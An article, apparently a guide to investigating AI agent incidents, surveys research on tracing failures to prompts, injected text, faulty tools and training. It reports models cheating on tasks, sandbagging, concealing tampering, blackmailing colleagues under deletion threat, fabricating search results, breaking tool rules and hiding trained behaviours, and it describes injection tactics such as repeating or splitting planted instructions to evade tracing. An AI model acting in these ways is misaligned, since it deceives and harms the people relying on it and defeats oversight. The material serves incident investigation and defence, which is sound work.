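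Aditya and Gerson tested whether a model cheated because the stakes seemed high, but their edit had an unintended side effect. They gave Kimi K2 Thinking a number-guessing task in which it could cheat by reading the file that held the answer. It cheated in 76.8% of runs when the task was presented as a serious assessment and in 56.5% when it was presented as a casual game. The model's written reasoning showed that the casual setting also made it more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick. That probably encouraged cheating, so the true effect of the stakes may have been larger than the 20 percentage points they measured.

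An edit can also fail to change what the investigator meant to change. In another test, DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, apparently because it misunderstood what the user wanted. The researchers added a sentence saying they wanted an accurate picture of its maximum ability, and it still deliberately did badly in 34.9%. If they had stopped there, they might have concluded that misunderstanding explained less than half of the behaviour. When they made clearer changes to the test materials, the rate fell to 4.2%. Reading a few transcripts after every edit is the best protection against both kinds of mistake.

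The point where a re-run starts can also bias the result. Kimi K2.5 cheated at the guessing task in 6 of 99 ordinary runs. When Aditya and Gerson restarted one of the cheating runs after its first paragraph of reasoning, the model cheated in 25 of 29 re-runs. That paragraph dwelt on the rules of the task but didn't mention cheating. An investigator who restarted from just after that paragraph would have estimated the cheating rate at 86% instead of 6%.

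Earlier misconduct in the context can also change how a model behaves. The researchers planted a note in which a "previous instance" of DeepSeek R1 admitted to tampering with a test, and R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, R1 concealed it in 7.4%. Similarly, replays that start after an assistant's first wrong refund measure how readily it makes more. To learn why it made the first one, the shop has to start the replay before that refund.

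### How well automated investigators do

CHIVE shows that much of this work can be automated. An AI investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads a model's responses, picks out an unexpected behaviour and tests 10 to 15 edits in a thorough investigation. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

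An investigation costs about $1 to $2, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The results are fairly dependable. A second agent that repeated the edits from a short description got the same result for about 90% of them, and a separate check rejected about 10% for changing more than one thing. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured effects as reliable and the written explanations as possibly wrong, which is a good rule for incident reports too.

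They also tested whether investigators could skip the experiments by looking inside the model. An AI predictor read a transcript and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. None of the tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

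In Anthropic's summary of the work, the researchers conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive. The tools have helped on models deliberately trained to have a hidden quirk, and they may help with more complex behaviour than CHIVE usually finds. But when a team can make the edit and re-run the incident, it should do so.

A separate line of research tries to find the faulty agent or step by reading the log of a failed run. In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced a set of such logs called Who&When, on which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy considerably by tracing how information passes between steps. Newer tests give very different results.

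| Test | Source of the failures | Best reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Agents' own mistakes | Agent 72.3%, exact step 52.7% (DeFA) |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Planted errors | Agent 85.4%, exact step 80.3%, type of error 41.0% (DeFA) |
| TRAVERSE | Agents' own mistakes in long tasks | First mistake 26.8% in software and 32.3% in computer use (best general model) |

The high scores on Who&When Pro need some caution because planted errors can leave traces. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then plants one error, so the correct answer is known for 12,326 runs. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program to score each step without comparing it with any other. In two of the agent systems, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs. On another test, it found 65.7% of planted errors but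 only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, did slightly better on the natural ones.

DeFA uses general models that weren't trained on the answers, so it may depend less on these traces. Even so, investigators of real incidents should pay more attention to results on natural failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) also recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content, such as always blaming the last step.

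TRAVERSE is probably the closest to a real investigation. Rahman, Kim and colleagues built it from long runs in which people had marked the first mistake (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 2026). The six general models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, did worse as runs got longer. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. Scout, a much smaller model the researchers trained for the task, beats all six.

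The weakness of most of these methods is that they name a cause without re-running the incident to test it. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, but DeFA estimates which error that is by reading the record of the run and never makes the correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that investigators should attribute a failure to something in an agent's history only if a re-run supports the claim or experiments have validated the method.

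In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had their investigator decide whether a coding agent had failed through its own limitations or because the task was defective. They gave it a working copy of the environment in which to run code and tests. The best version agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.833 against 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's own failures to the task, which could lead a company to repair a tool that was working.

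An automated locator can still save time if investigators treat its answer as a hypothesis. The shop can correct the step flagged by the locator and re-run the session from there. If the guess is wrong and the fault still occurs in 13% of runs, there is a 98% chance of seeing it at least once in 30 re-runs.

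## Testing whether a prompt, injected text or a faulty tool was the cause

Finding the step at which the assistant asked for $4,000 doesn't explain why it asked. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the purchase, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call only carries out a decision the agent had already made, so an investigator who blames the call will fix the wrong thing. The investigator has to examine what the agent had read before it decided.

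Prompts, injected text and tool results all reach the model as text in its context. Investigators therefore start with the exact text the scaffolding sent, which may differ from the prompt file in the company's records or from a web page as it looks today. They then need to label each part with its origin. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a security system for agents, does this for every value in a risky tool call by recording which tool produced it. If the number 4,000 appears in only one place in the refund session, the shop can identify that place as a likely source before running any tests. But an instruction can influence the model without containing the number, and *Agent-Sentry* warns that agents sometimes follow an instruction they found in a document while attributing the value to the user.

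### Finding the line in the prompt

The shop should first restore the last prompt that worked. If the failure rate drops, it can find the responsible line by restoring half of the changed lines at a time. With 40 changed lines, this takes at most six rounds if a single line is responsible. If several lines are involved, the test can show this only when a split puts them in different halves. If the failure then stops whichever half is restored, it needs lines from both halves. If it continues whichever half is restored, each half contains enough to cause it.

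A record of who changed the prompt and when is also useful but can be incomplete. When Grok kept raising "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change made to the chatbot's prompt in the early hours of 14 May, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI admitting that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. An investigator who checked only the approved changes could have missed the cause.

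xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, as IT-Online reports, and by promising stricter checks on employees. It did not disclose the wording of the change or who had made it. Grok offered its own version, in which the prompt had told it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly treats that as unreliable, since a model can invent an account of its own instructions. The company's explanation fits the timing, because Grok seemed normal again the next day, but outsiders can't test it without the text. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. After two such incidents, the ease with which employees could edit the prompt was probably a more important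 finding than whatever one of them had written.

xAI's July explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was much more detailed. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the chatbot added instructions that the company had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then ran ablations (tests with parts removed) and singled out three lines. These were instructions to be blunt and not worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post being answered, and to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce whatever views were already in the thread, including hate speech.

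This is a good explanation because it can be tested. The three lines should do far more damage in a hateful thread than in one about gardening. But xAI gave no failure rates, numbers of runs or separate results for each line, so it isn't clear whether all three were necessary. Another possible cause was a change to Grok's public instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had updated them to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Somebody reading only the public prompt would have found that line and might well have stopped looking before learning that other code was adding old instructions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that on 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. Comparing Grok's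 replies to similar threads under each dated version of the instructions would help separate the two possible causes.

The same symptom soon returned with a different cause. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the new Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Deleting the three lines would not have prevented this. It also didn't require a planted instruction, because the pages were about Grok's earlier behaviour. An investigator who treated every "MechaHitler" answer as part of one incident would have mixed up a prompt fault with a search result.

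### What removing a sentence can excuse

Removing one sentence can also change how alarming a behaviour looks. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere gave 16 models a mission, a threat to that mission, and a chance to remove the threat by blackmailing a colleague. All 16 did so, according to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*. Many readers took such results as evidence that models want to preserve themselves.

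In *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Hopman and colleagues examined models that blackmail people when threatened with deletion. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what this implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Claude Opus 4.1 resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs with that instruction and 18% without it.

So about four-fifths of the blackmail depended on a sentence that doesn't mention blackmail. That is a good reason not to quote 86% as the model's natural rate, and it weakens the case for a strong drive that appears whatever the prompt. It also matters for prompt writers, who might include a similar sentence to make an agent more thoughtful. The sentence doesn't excuse the blackmail, because the instruction was to write an analysis, which didn't require the model to threaten anybody. Without the sentence, the model still blackmailed in 18% of runs,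 which would be intolerable in a real office. The experiment also can't show whether the sentence created a motive or only drew the model's attention to one.

*Thought Branches* (2025) looked for the motive in the written reasoning of four models, by regenerating sentences and measuring the effect on the decision to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, while sentences that laid out a plan had a larger one. This fits Hopman's result, but only loosely, because a prompt can influence a decision without the influence showing up in particular sentences of the reasoning.

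### Testing a planted passage

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a message to the model, from indirect injection, in which the attacker puts them in something the model will read later, such as a web page or a tool's response. EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, was indirect. Injected text can change which tool an agent picks, the values it passes to the tool, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

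*Agent-Sentry* has a useful working test for spotting injected text. A passage is suspicious if it gives the AI agent orders instead of containing what that kind of source ordinarily contains. For example, a customer's email asking the shop for a refund is ordinary, but one telling the assistant to ignore the refund limit is suspicious.

Finding such a passage doesn't prove that it caused anything. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, collected 1,351 runs and marked what caused the agent's behaviour in each. In one of their examples, a tool result contains an injected instruction but the agent simply finishes the user's task, so they name the user's request as the cause. The shop can test a suspicious passage in three ways, a sequence proposed here for incidents:

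- **Delete it.** Re-run the session with harmless text in its place. If the failure rate drops, the passage contributed.
- **Move it.** Put the same words in the user's own message, then in a block clearly marked as outside material. If the model obeys only in the first position, better marking may protect the shop. If it obeys in both, the shop needs a different defence.
- **Try it elsewhere.** Add the passage to sessions that originally went well. If those fail too, every session that loads the passage is at risk. If they don't, something else in the original session helped it work.

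All these runs should be judged by whether the harm occurred, because planted text can cause harm even when the model doesn't obey it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing fake defamatory content about Anthropic and then made up different results. This looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had taken the content for a prompt injection, and that its training to ignore such attacks had led to the behaviour. The planted text was a cause, but a monitor checking whether the model obeyed it would have found nothing wrong.

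### Tracing an output to a passage

If the context runs to hundreds of pages, the shop can't test every passage by hand. Tracing methods rank the passages by how much each one seems to have contributed to an output. The simplest is leave-one-out, which compares how likely the model is to write the recorded output with and without a passage:

*score = log P(output | full context) − log P(output | context without the passage)*

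An attacker can defeat this method by planting the same instruction five times. Removing one copy leaves four, so the output remains just as likely and every copy gets a score near zero. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AttnTrace* on question-answering tasks with contexts averaging about 11,000 words. Each method had to select five passages. In the results below, precision is the share of the selected passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of all passages containing planted text that the method selected.

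| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model which passages it used | 22% | 17% | 2 | An attacker can tell the model to cite the wrong ones |
| Leave one passage out | 17% | 13% | 192 | Misses repeated instructions |
| Show the model one passage at a time | 94% | 77% | 4 | Can miss passages that work only together |
| TracLLM | 94% | 77% | 404 | Slow |
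| AttnTrace | 99% | 81% | 22 | Needs access to a model's internal weights |

*TracLLM* (2025) looks for influential passages by trying different combinations of them. AttnTrace uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each earlier word affects the one a model is processing. Averaging these over a whole passage would dilute the effect of the few words that matter, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each passage. Several planted passages also split the model's attention, so the method scores a random 40% of the passages, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. Its recall couldn't reach 100% in this test because planted instructions often ran across two passages and AttnTrace could name only five passages.

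Companies that rent a model usually can't see its attention weights, so Wang and colleagues also used a small open model to trace the outputs of closed ones. With three instructions planted in each context, the small model identified 92% of the planted passages behind GPT-5's wrong answers. When the researchers deleted the five top-ranked passages and ran GPT-5 again, the attack's success rate fell from 60% to zero. The deletion is better evidence than the ranking because it tested the small model's findings on GPT-5, the model that had failed.

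Attackers can also split an instruction into pieces that look harmless separately. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of these pieces when it flagged five passages. When it flagged ten, it found 88% to 98%, but more than half of the flagged passages were clean. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a detector to pick out the injected instructions. The method did well in the paper's own tests, but when Wang and colleagues tried it on long contexts, 93% of the text it marked was clean.

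An agent's actions are harder to trace because one action can have several sources. An airline agent that cancels a booking may have relied on a policy for permission and on a customer for the booking number. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the investigator asks a specific question, such as where the booking number came from. Small open models then compare the recorded action with an alternative that lacks the detail in question, and the method measures which parts of the history affect that comparison most. It found the correct source in 64.5% of cases, against 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general model tested. Newer models may well do better. Asking about a different aspect of the same action made the original source much harder to find, so a shop investigating a refund should ask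 "Where did the amount come from?" rather than "What caused the refund?"

The best method also depends on the behaviour. In the runs that Chen, Sun and colleagues collected, leave-one-out ranked the true source first for about 60% of unsafe actions in two of the three test sets, but for only 37% of ordinary actions. A method that reveals the history one piece at a time ranked it first for 34% of unsafe actions and 62% of ordinary ones.

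A more basic problem is that a tracing method always ranks some passage first, even when the model itself made the mistake. If the model misplaced a decimal point, an investigator may take the top-ranked passage for the cause. Liu and colleagues caution that their traces describe evidence in the visible history and don't establish causal mechanisms inside the model. CoSAI adds that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools too. A model that reads a poisoned log also reads the instruction in it, so it should run in an isolated environment without the original agent's permissions.

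*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) objects to deletion as the final test because removing a step puts the system in a situation it would never normally meet. It prefers to have the model take the step again under the same conditions. That works for the model's own steps, but it can't test the effect of a planted email, which stays in place when the step is repeated. The nearest equivalent for a document is to replace it with what would normally have been there, such as the last clean version of the page.

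### Poisoned documents and hostile tool descriptions

Many assistants search a store of documents and add the best matches to the context. An attacker who can add to the store can mislead the assistant with false information, without writing any instructions. A page falsely stating that the refund limit for kitchen goods is $5,000 would pass *Agent-Sentry*'s test because it contains no instructions, and PromptLocate isn't designed to find it. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, three planted texts per question raised the share of answers that matched the attacker's target from 6% to 49%. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest reduced it to 4%.

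CoSAI recommends logging which documents each session retrieved. The shop can then look for a document that appears more often in bad sessions than in good ones, and check when it entered the store and who could edit it. Repeating the same search on a backup from before that date tests whether the document mattered. Until the shop has repeated the search, quarantining the whole source, as CoSAI advises, is safer than deleting one page, because the next-best match may be planted too. An outdated policy page can cause the same refunds. The shop should be able to tell from the edit history whether the page was outdated or planted, and it needs to look for an intruder only if the page was planted.

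Some attacks on an agent's memory work only when a request contains a phrase the attacker has chosen. A replay with a paraphrased request would not trigger such an attack, so the investigator should keep the customer's original wording, including any typing errors.

Each tool comes with a short description of what it does, and Ezell and colleagues note that an innocuous-looking tool can carry hostile instructions there. *ClawGuard* (2026) explains that the model reads these descriptions while planning, before it calls any tool. A weather tool could therefore affect a refund without ever being called, so the line list needs to record the tools available in each session as well as those called. To test the description, the shop can replace it with a plain one while keeping the tool connected, then restore the original and disconnect the tool. The shop should save the description with each session,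 because the tool's provider may be able to change it without the shop releasing anything.

### Checking the tools and the code between them

Testing for a tool fault starts with checking whether the model's request was correct. The shop needs records of what the model wrote, what the scaffolding sent and what the tool received. If the model wrote 40.00 and the payment service received 4000, the fault lies in the code between them. If the correct request reached the tool but the result was wrong, the tool is at fault. If the model wrote the wrong amount, it may have made a mistake or followed outdated documentation.

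The shop can then send the recorded request to a test copy of the tool with no model involved. This takes much less work than replaying a model hundreds of times, because most ordinary software returns the same answer to the same request. The exceptions are intermittent faults, such as those that occur under heavy load.

| Fault | What it might look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden error | The status code means success, but the text contains an error message | Compare the code with the text of the result |
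| Truncated result | The refund policy breaks off before the line with the limit | Compare its length with the full document |
| Stale result | The lookup returns last month's price | Compare it with the live database at the time of the incident |
| Changed schema (the agreed layout of the data) | The "amount" field now includes the whole order instead of one item | Compare the result with the documentation the model had |
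| Wrong permissions | The lookup returns nothing, or the assistant can refund other people's orders | List what its key allowed on that day |

A tool's result can also be correct but never reach the model in full. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding doesn't show it all the error messages. To someone reading the complete log, the agent would seem to have ignored the messages it never received. The Claude Code bug that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning was misleading in the same way.

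A broken tool can make a model look dishonest. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment by Singh in which Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one specified tool. When that tool was corrupted, the model broke the rule, which could plausibly have been deliberate deception. Singh then added instructions for what to do if the tool failed, and the behaviour disappeared.

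Under the original instructions, the model had to finish a task but had no permitted way to do so once the tool was corrupted. Repairing the tool or adding an instruction for what to do when it failed would have prevented the violation. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model was set on deceiving people, since such a model would have had little reason to stop after either change. The violation was still unacceptable, because the model could have reported that the tool was broken, and a user who relied on the rule would have been misled whatever the model's intent. Any team that writes "use only this tool" should also say what to do when the tool fails, and investigators should check for that gap before they draw conclusions about honesty.

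### A malformed amount or a planted line?

Suppose the shop investigates another $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle and finds two possible causes in the same order lookup result. The price field contains "4000" with no decimal point or currency, and the delivery notes contain a line telling the assistant to refund 4,000. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) observes that the data an agent needs follows a set format, while injections often sit in the extra text around it. Here the formatted field and the extra text are both wrong, and both contain the number 4,000.

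The shop can separate the possible causes by giving each one a different number. It edits the saved session so that the kettle cost $55, which makes the malformed price "5500", and changes the planted line to ask for 3,000. It then runs four versions 200 times each. The results below are invented.

| Order lookup result | Refunded $5,500 | Refunded $3,000 | Refunded $55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed price and planted line | 54 | 2 | 144 |
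| Malformed price only | 57 | 0 | 143 |
| Planted line only | 0 | 3 | 197 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 200 |

In the version closest to the incident, 54 of the 56 wrong refunds match the malformed price, so the price almost certainly caused the loss. It does as much damage without the planted line, so the line wasn't making the assistant careless, and deleting it alone would not have stopped the wrong refunds. But the assistant did obey the line in 5 of the 400 runs that contained it, and the figure 3,000 appeared nowhere else in those sessions. If the shop had repaired only the price field, an attacker could still have used a planted line, which works about once in 80 attempts.

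Investigators could have got an early hint from the logs, because a malformed price should affect many customers, while a planted line should affect only the sessions in which the model read it. The message's wording is less reliable evidence, because an ordinary error message can also contain an instruction, such as "retry with the amount in cents". The tool's owner can confirm whether the message is in the code.

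### Should the model have resisted?

Many people would object that this puts too little blame on the model. A careful employee wouldn't refund $4,000 for a kettle because of a note in an old email, and some models are clearly more careful than others. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes two Claude models that encountered the same planted pop-up while removing an item from a list of favourites. Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as suspicious and ignored it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated it as a real security request and clicked "Authorize". If the text is identical and only one model acts on it, it seems odd to blame the text.

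Both explanations can be true. The pop-up triggered the incident, since Sonnet would have had nothing to authorise without it, but Sonnet's gullibility and its permission to click on such pop-ups made the incident possible. Investigators can test the trigger by removing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They can then test what made the incident possible by keeping the trigger and changing the model, the permissions or the filter.

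The distinction matters for the repair because deleting a planted email stops only that attack. The attacker can write another, so a lasting repair usually has to change something in the system. That is the best argument for the objection that the model should have resisted. But the objection applies equally to every successful injection, so it doesn't help the shop find the email, the open document store or the missing refund limit. The shop probably can't retrain the model anyway. More suspicion isn't always better either. Claude Opus 4.5 mistook search results for an attack and made up its own results.

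When a tool is faulty, it's fairer to ask whether the model could have noticed the fault. In the kettle case it could, because the customer's message gave the price, and the assistant got the refund right in most runs. If the malformed field had been its only source for the price, even an excellent model might have got the refund wrong, and it would be unfair to blame the model.

xAI and Elon Musk gave different explanations for Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025. xAI blamed old instructions added by a code update, while Musk complained on 12 July of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports. Czopek concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the posts it drew on had all probably played a part. xAI and Musk could both be right, since the update could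 have triggered the replies and the training could have made them possible. xAI could test this by giving the same three lines and the same threads to several other models. If those models gave civil replies, Grok's training would be the next thing to check.

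## Testing whether training data or rewards were the cause

If other models stayed civil when given the three prompt lines blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies, the cause would more likely be something Grok had learned in training. This is the hardest kind of cause to test. An investigator can remove a sentence from a saved session in minutes, but removing an example from a model's training means retraining the model, which usually only the developer can do. It's worth first collecting evidence that is easier to get.

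### What points to training

Suppose the shop's assistant started approving refunds for goods bought years ago only after the shop moved to a new model version. Staff replace the system prompt with one neutral line and disconnect the tools. They give both the new and old versions the refund policy and a customer's message, and ask for a decision. The new version wrongly approves the refund in 48 of 200 runs, and the old one in 2 of 200.

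Both versions were given the same text and no tools, so the difference must come from the model or from the servers that run it. The shop can check for a server fault by running the same version through another cloud provider. If the wrong approvals continue there, training is the most likely explanation.

The simplified prompt has to keep the words that set off the behaviour. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test of the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The model refused every time it was asked to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of runs when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". A copy saved one training stage earlier refused both forms of the request, so the stage in between must have made the model sensitive to the wording. An investigator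 who deleted the words in brackets would see the harm disappear and might blame the prompt instead of the training.

If the predecessor misbehaves too, that doesn't clear training. Both versions may have learned from the same faulty data.

### Planted data, bad data and bad rewards

Several faults in training could make the assistant too generous, and customers who see only the finished model may be unable to tell them apart. The table is a proposed guide to what the developer could look for.

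| Fault | How it could cause wrong refunds | What the developer might find |
|---|---|---|
| Planted data | Somebody published pages that pair a certain phrase with refunds | Documents with a common origin and no honest purpose |
| Accidental bad data | Graders marked the more generous of two answers as the better one | Wrong labels across many sources |
| Badly chosen reward | Customers gave high ratings to answers that gave them money | Higher scores for generous answers to the same request |
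| Missing training | No training example involved a payment tool | No bad examples, but fewer errors once the developer adds good ones |

A narrow trigger doesn't prove an attack. The bracketed word limit worked much like a secret password, but there is no sign that anybody planted it. Planted triggers can also be broader than the attacker intended. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a model to drop its refusals when a request mentioned Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama worked too.

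Gaps in training are easy to overlook because there is no bad example to find. Anthropic considered three explanations for Claude's misbehaviour in the kind of test that produced blackmail: its safety training had encouraged the wrong behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or the safety training had gaps. The company now thinks gaps were largely responsible. When it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the safety training data was ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools.

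A problem with rewards can also become a problem with training data. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins because of a reward, and the habit then entered the fine-tuning data because the company reused answers its models had written. An investigator who found only the goblin-filled data might have deleted it and left the reward in place.

### Searching for a trigger from outside

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 models with backdoors and tested whether a defender could recover the triggers without the training data. The most successful method needs only the model's outputs. It adds one candidate word at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the bad behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

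An outsider shouldn't expect to do so well, because the researchers had put the real trigger among the roughly 24,000 random candidates and inserted each candidate in the same position as in training. Even with that help, one sweep takes about 3.6 million responses. False triggers are also common. In one model, 97% of the random candidates set off the bad behaviour, so the real trigger's top ranking was meaningless. A word search can't find every backdoor. One group of models turned negative whenever the conversation was about Elon Musk, whether or not the prompt contained any special word.

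Unlike these researchers, the shop has sessions that went wrong, and any trigger is probably somewhere in their text. Staff can repeatedly halve a customer's message, as they would a changed prompt, until they find the words that matter. They should then give the same words to the predecessor and to an unrelated model. If those models also approve bad refunds, the words are probably just persuasive. If only the new version reacts, the shop has a strong lead to send to the developer, who can search the training data for that phrase.

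### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Investigators with access to the weights can look for traces of what a model learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. They ran both versions on the first few words of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations (internal numbers). They translated this average into the words it most resembled. They also added a scaled-up copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions.

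One model had learned to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers exaggerated the difference this training had made and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about a cosy cat coffee. An AI agent given this kind of information about each model, plus five questions, identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only question the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions.

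These models are easier to interpret than most commercial ones because their fine-tuning data covered a single narrow subject. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average score never rose above 2 out of 5, the mark for naming the topic and little else. The kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. If the comparison turns up a subject related to the incident, it is a useful lead, but a developer whose model was trained on a broad mixture of data learns very little from finding nothing.

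The biggest difference between two versions may also have nothing to do with the incident. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe a method that doesn't need an earlier version for comparison. They collect good and bad answers to the same prompts, then estimate how much each internal feature (a recurring pattern in the activations) made the bad answer more likely than the good one. To check the estimate, they strengthen or suppress the feature and measure whether the behaviour changes.

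They tried this method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and on another that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature, associated with provocative language, ranked first in both. So the method can find what drives a behaviour inside a model, but finding the same feature in two models doesn't show that their training data had the same fault.

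### How well auditors find hidden behaviours

After an incident, a developer may want to know whether the same training taught the model anything else. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator can find behaviours without knowing what to look for. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They then trained every model not to admit its behaviour.

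The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under study, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time. At the end, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
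| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many openings that the model's answers must begin with | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Records from Petri, an automated auditor, using its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

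One of the models gave researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and treated everybody else normally. An investigator who only chatted with the model rarely noticed this. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

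The helper made such a difference because the investigator used its tools badly without one. For example, in two thirds of the runs where it could use plain text continuation, it never did. Some tools made the investigation worse. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those.

How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the tools. The easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had then learned not to confess by imitating good examples. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded with 51.3% of these models. The hardest had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and their later training also penalised confessions. The investigator succeeded with only 22.2% of those, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage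 points.

Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it on models that had been through the harsher training against confession. This doesn't contradict Minder's result, because none of these tools compared a model with an earlier version of it. Stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5 may do better, but a developer still shouldn't treat an audit that finds nothing as evidence that the model has no problem.

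### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

A developer who has the training data and saved copies of the model (checkpoints) can investigate the cause much further. Goodfire's study of OLMo 2 is a good example because the harmful behaviour arose by accident, whereas most tests of these methods use faults that researchers planted.

The first step is to find when the behaviour appeared. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. From a collection of real conversations, Goodfire took 120 harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, and ran each 100 times on the checkpoints before and after DPO. Harmful answers rose sharply after DPO, but only when the formatting instruction was present. That narrowed the search to the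 DPO data, which contained about 378,000 pairs.

The next step is to rank those pairs by their likely influence. Goodfire generated 150 other requests that the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one answered. It fed both responses to the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer. Averaging over the 150 requests gave a direction that represented the behaviour. Goodfire did the same subtraction for every training pair and scored how closely the two directions matched:

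*score = cosine similarity (harmful answer − refusal, accepted answer − rejected answer)*

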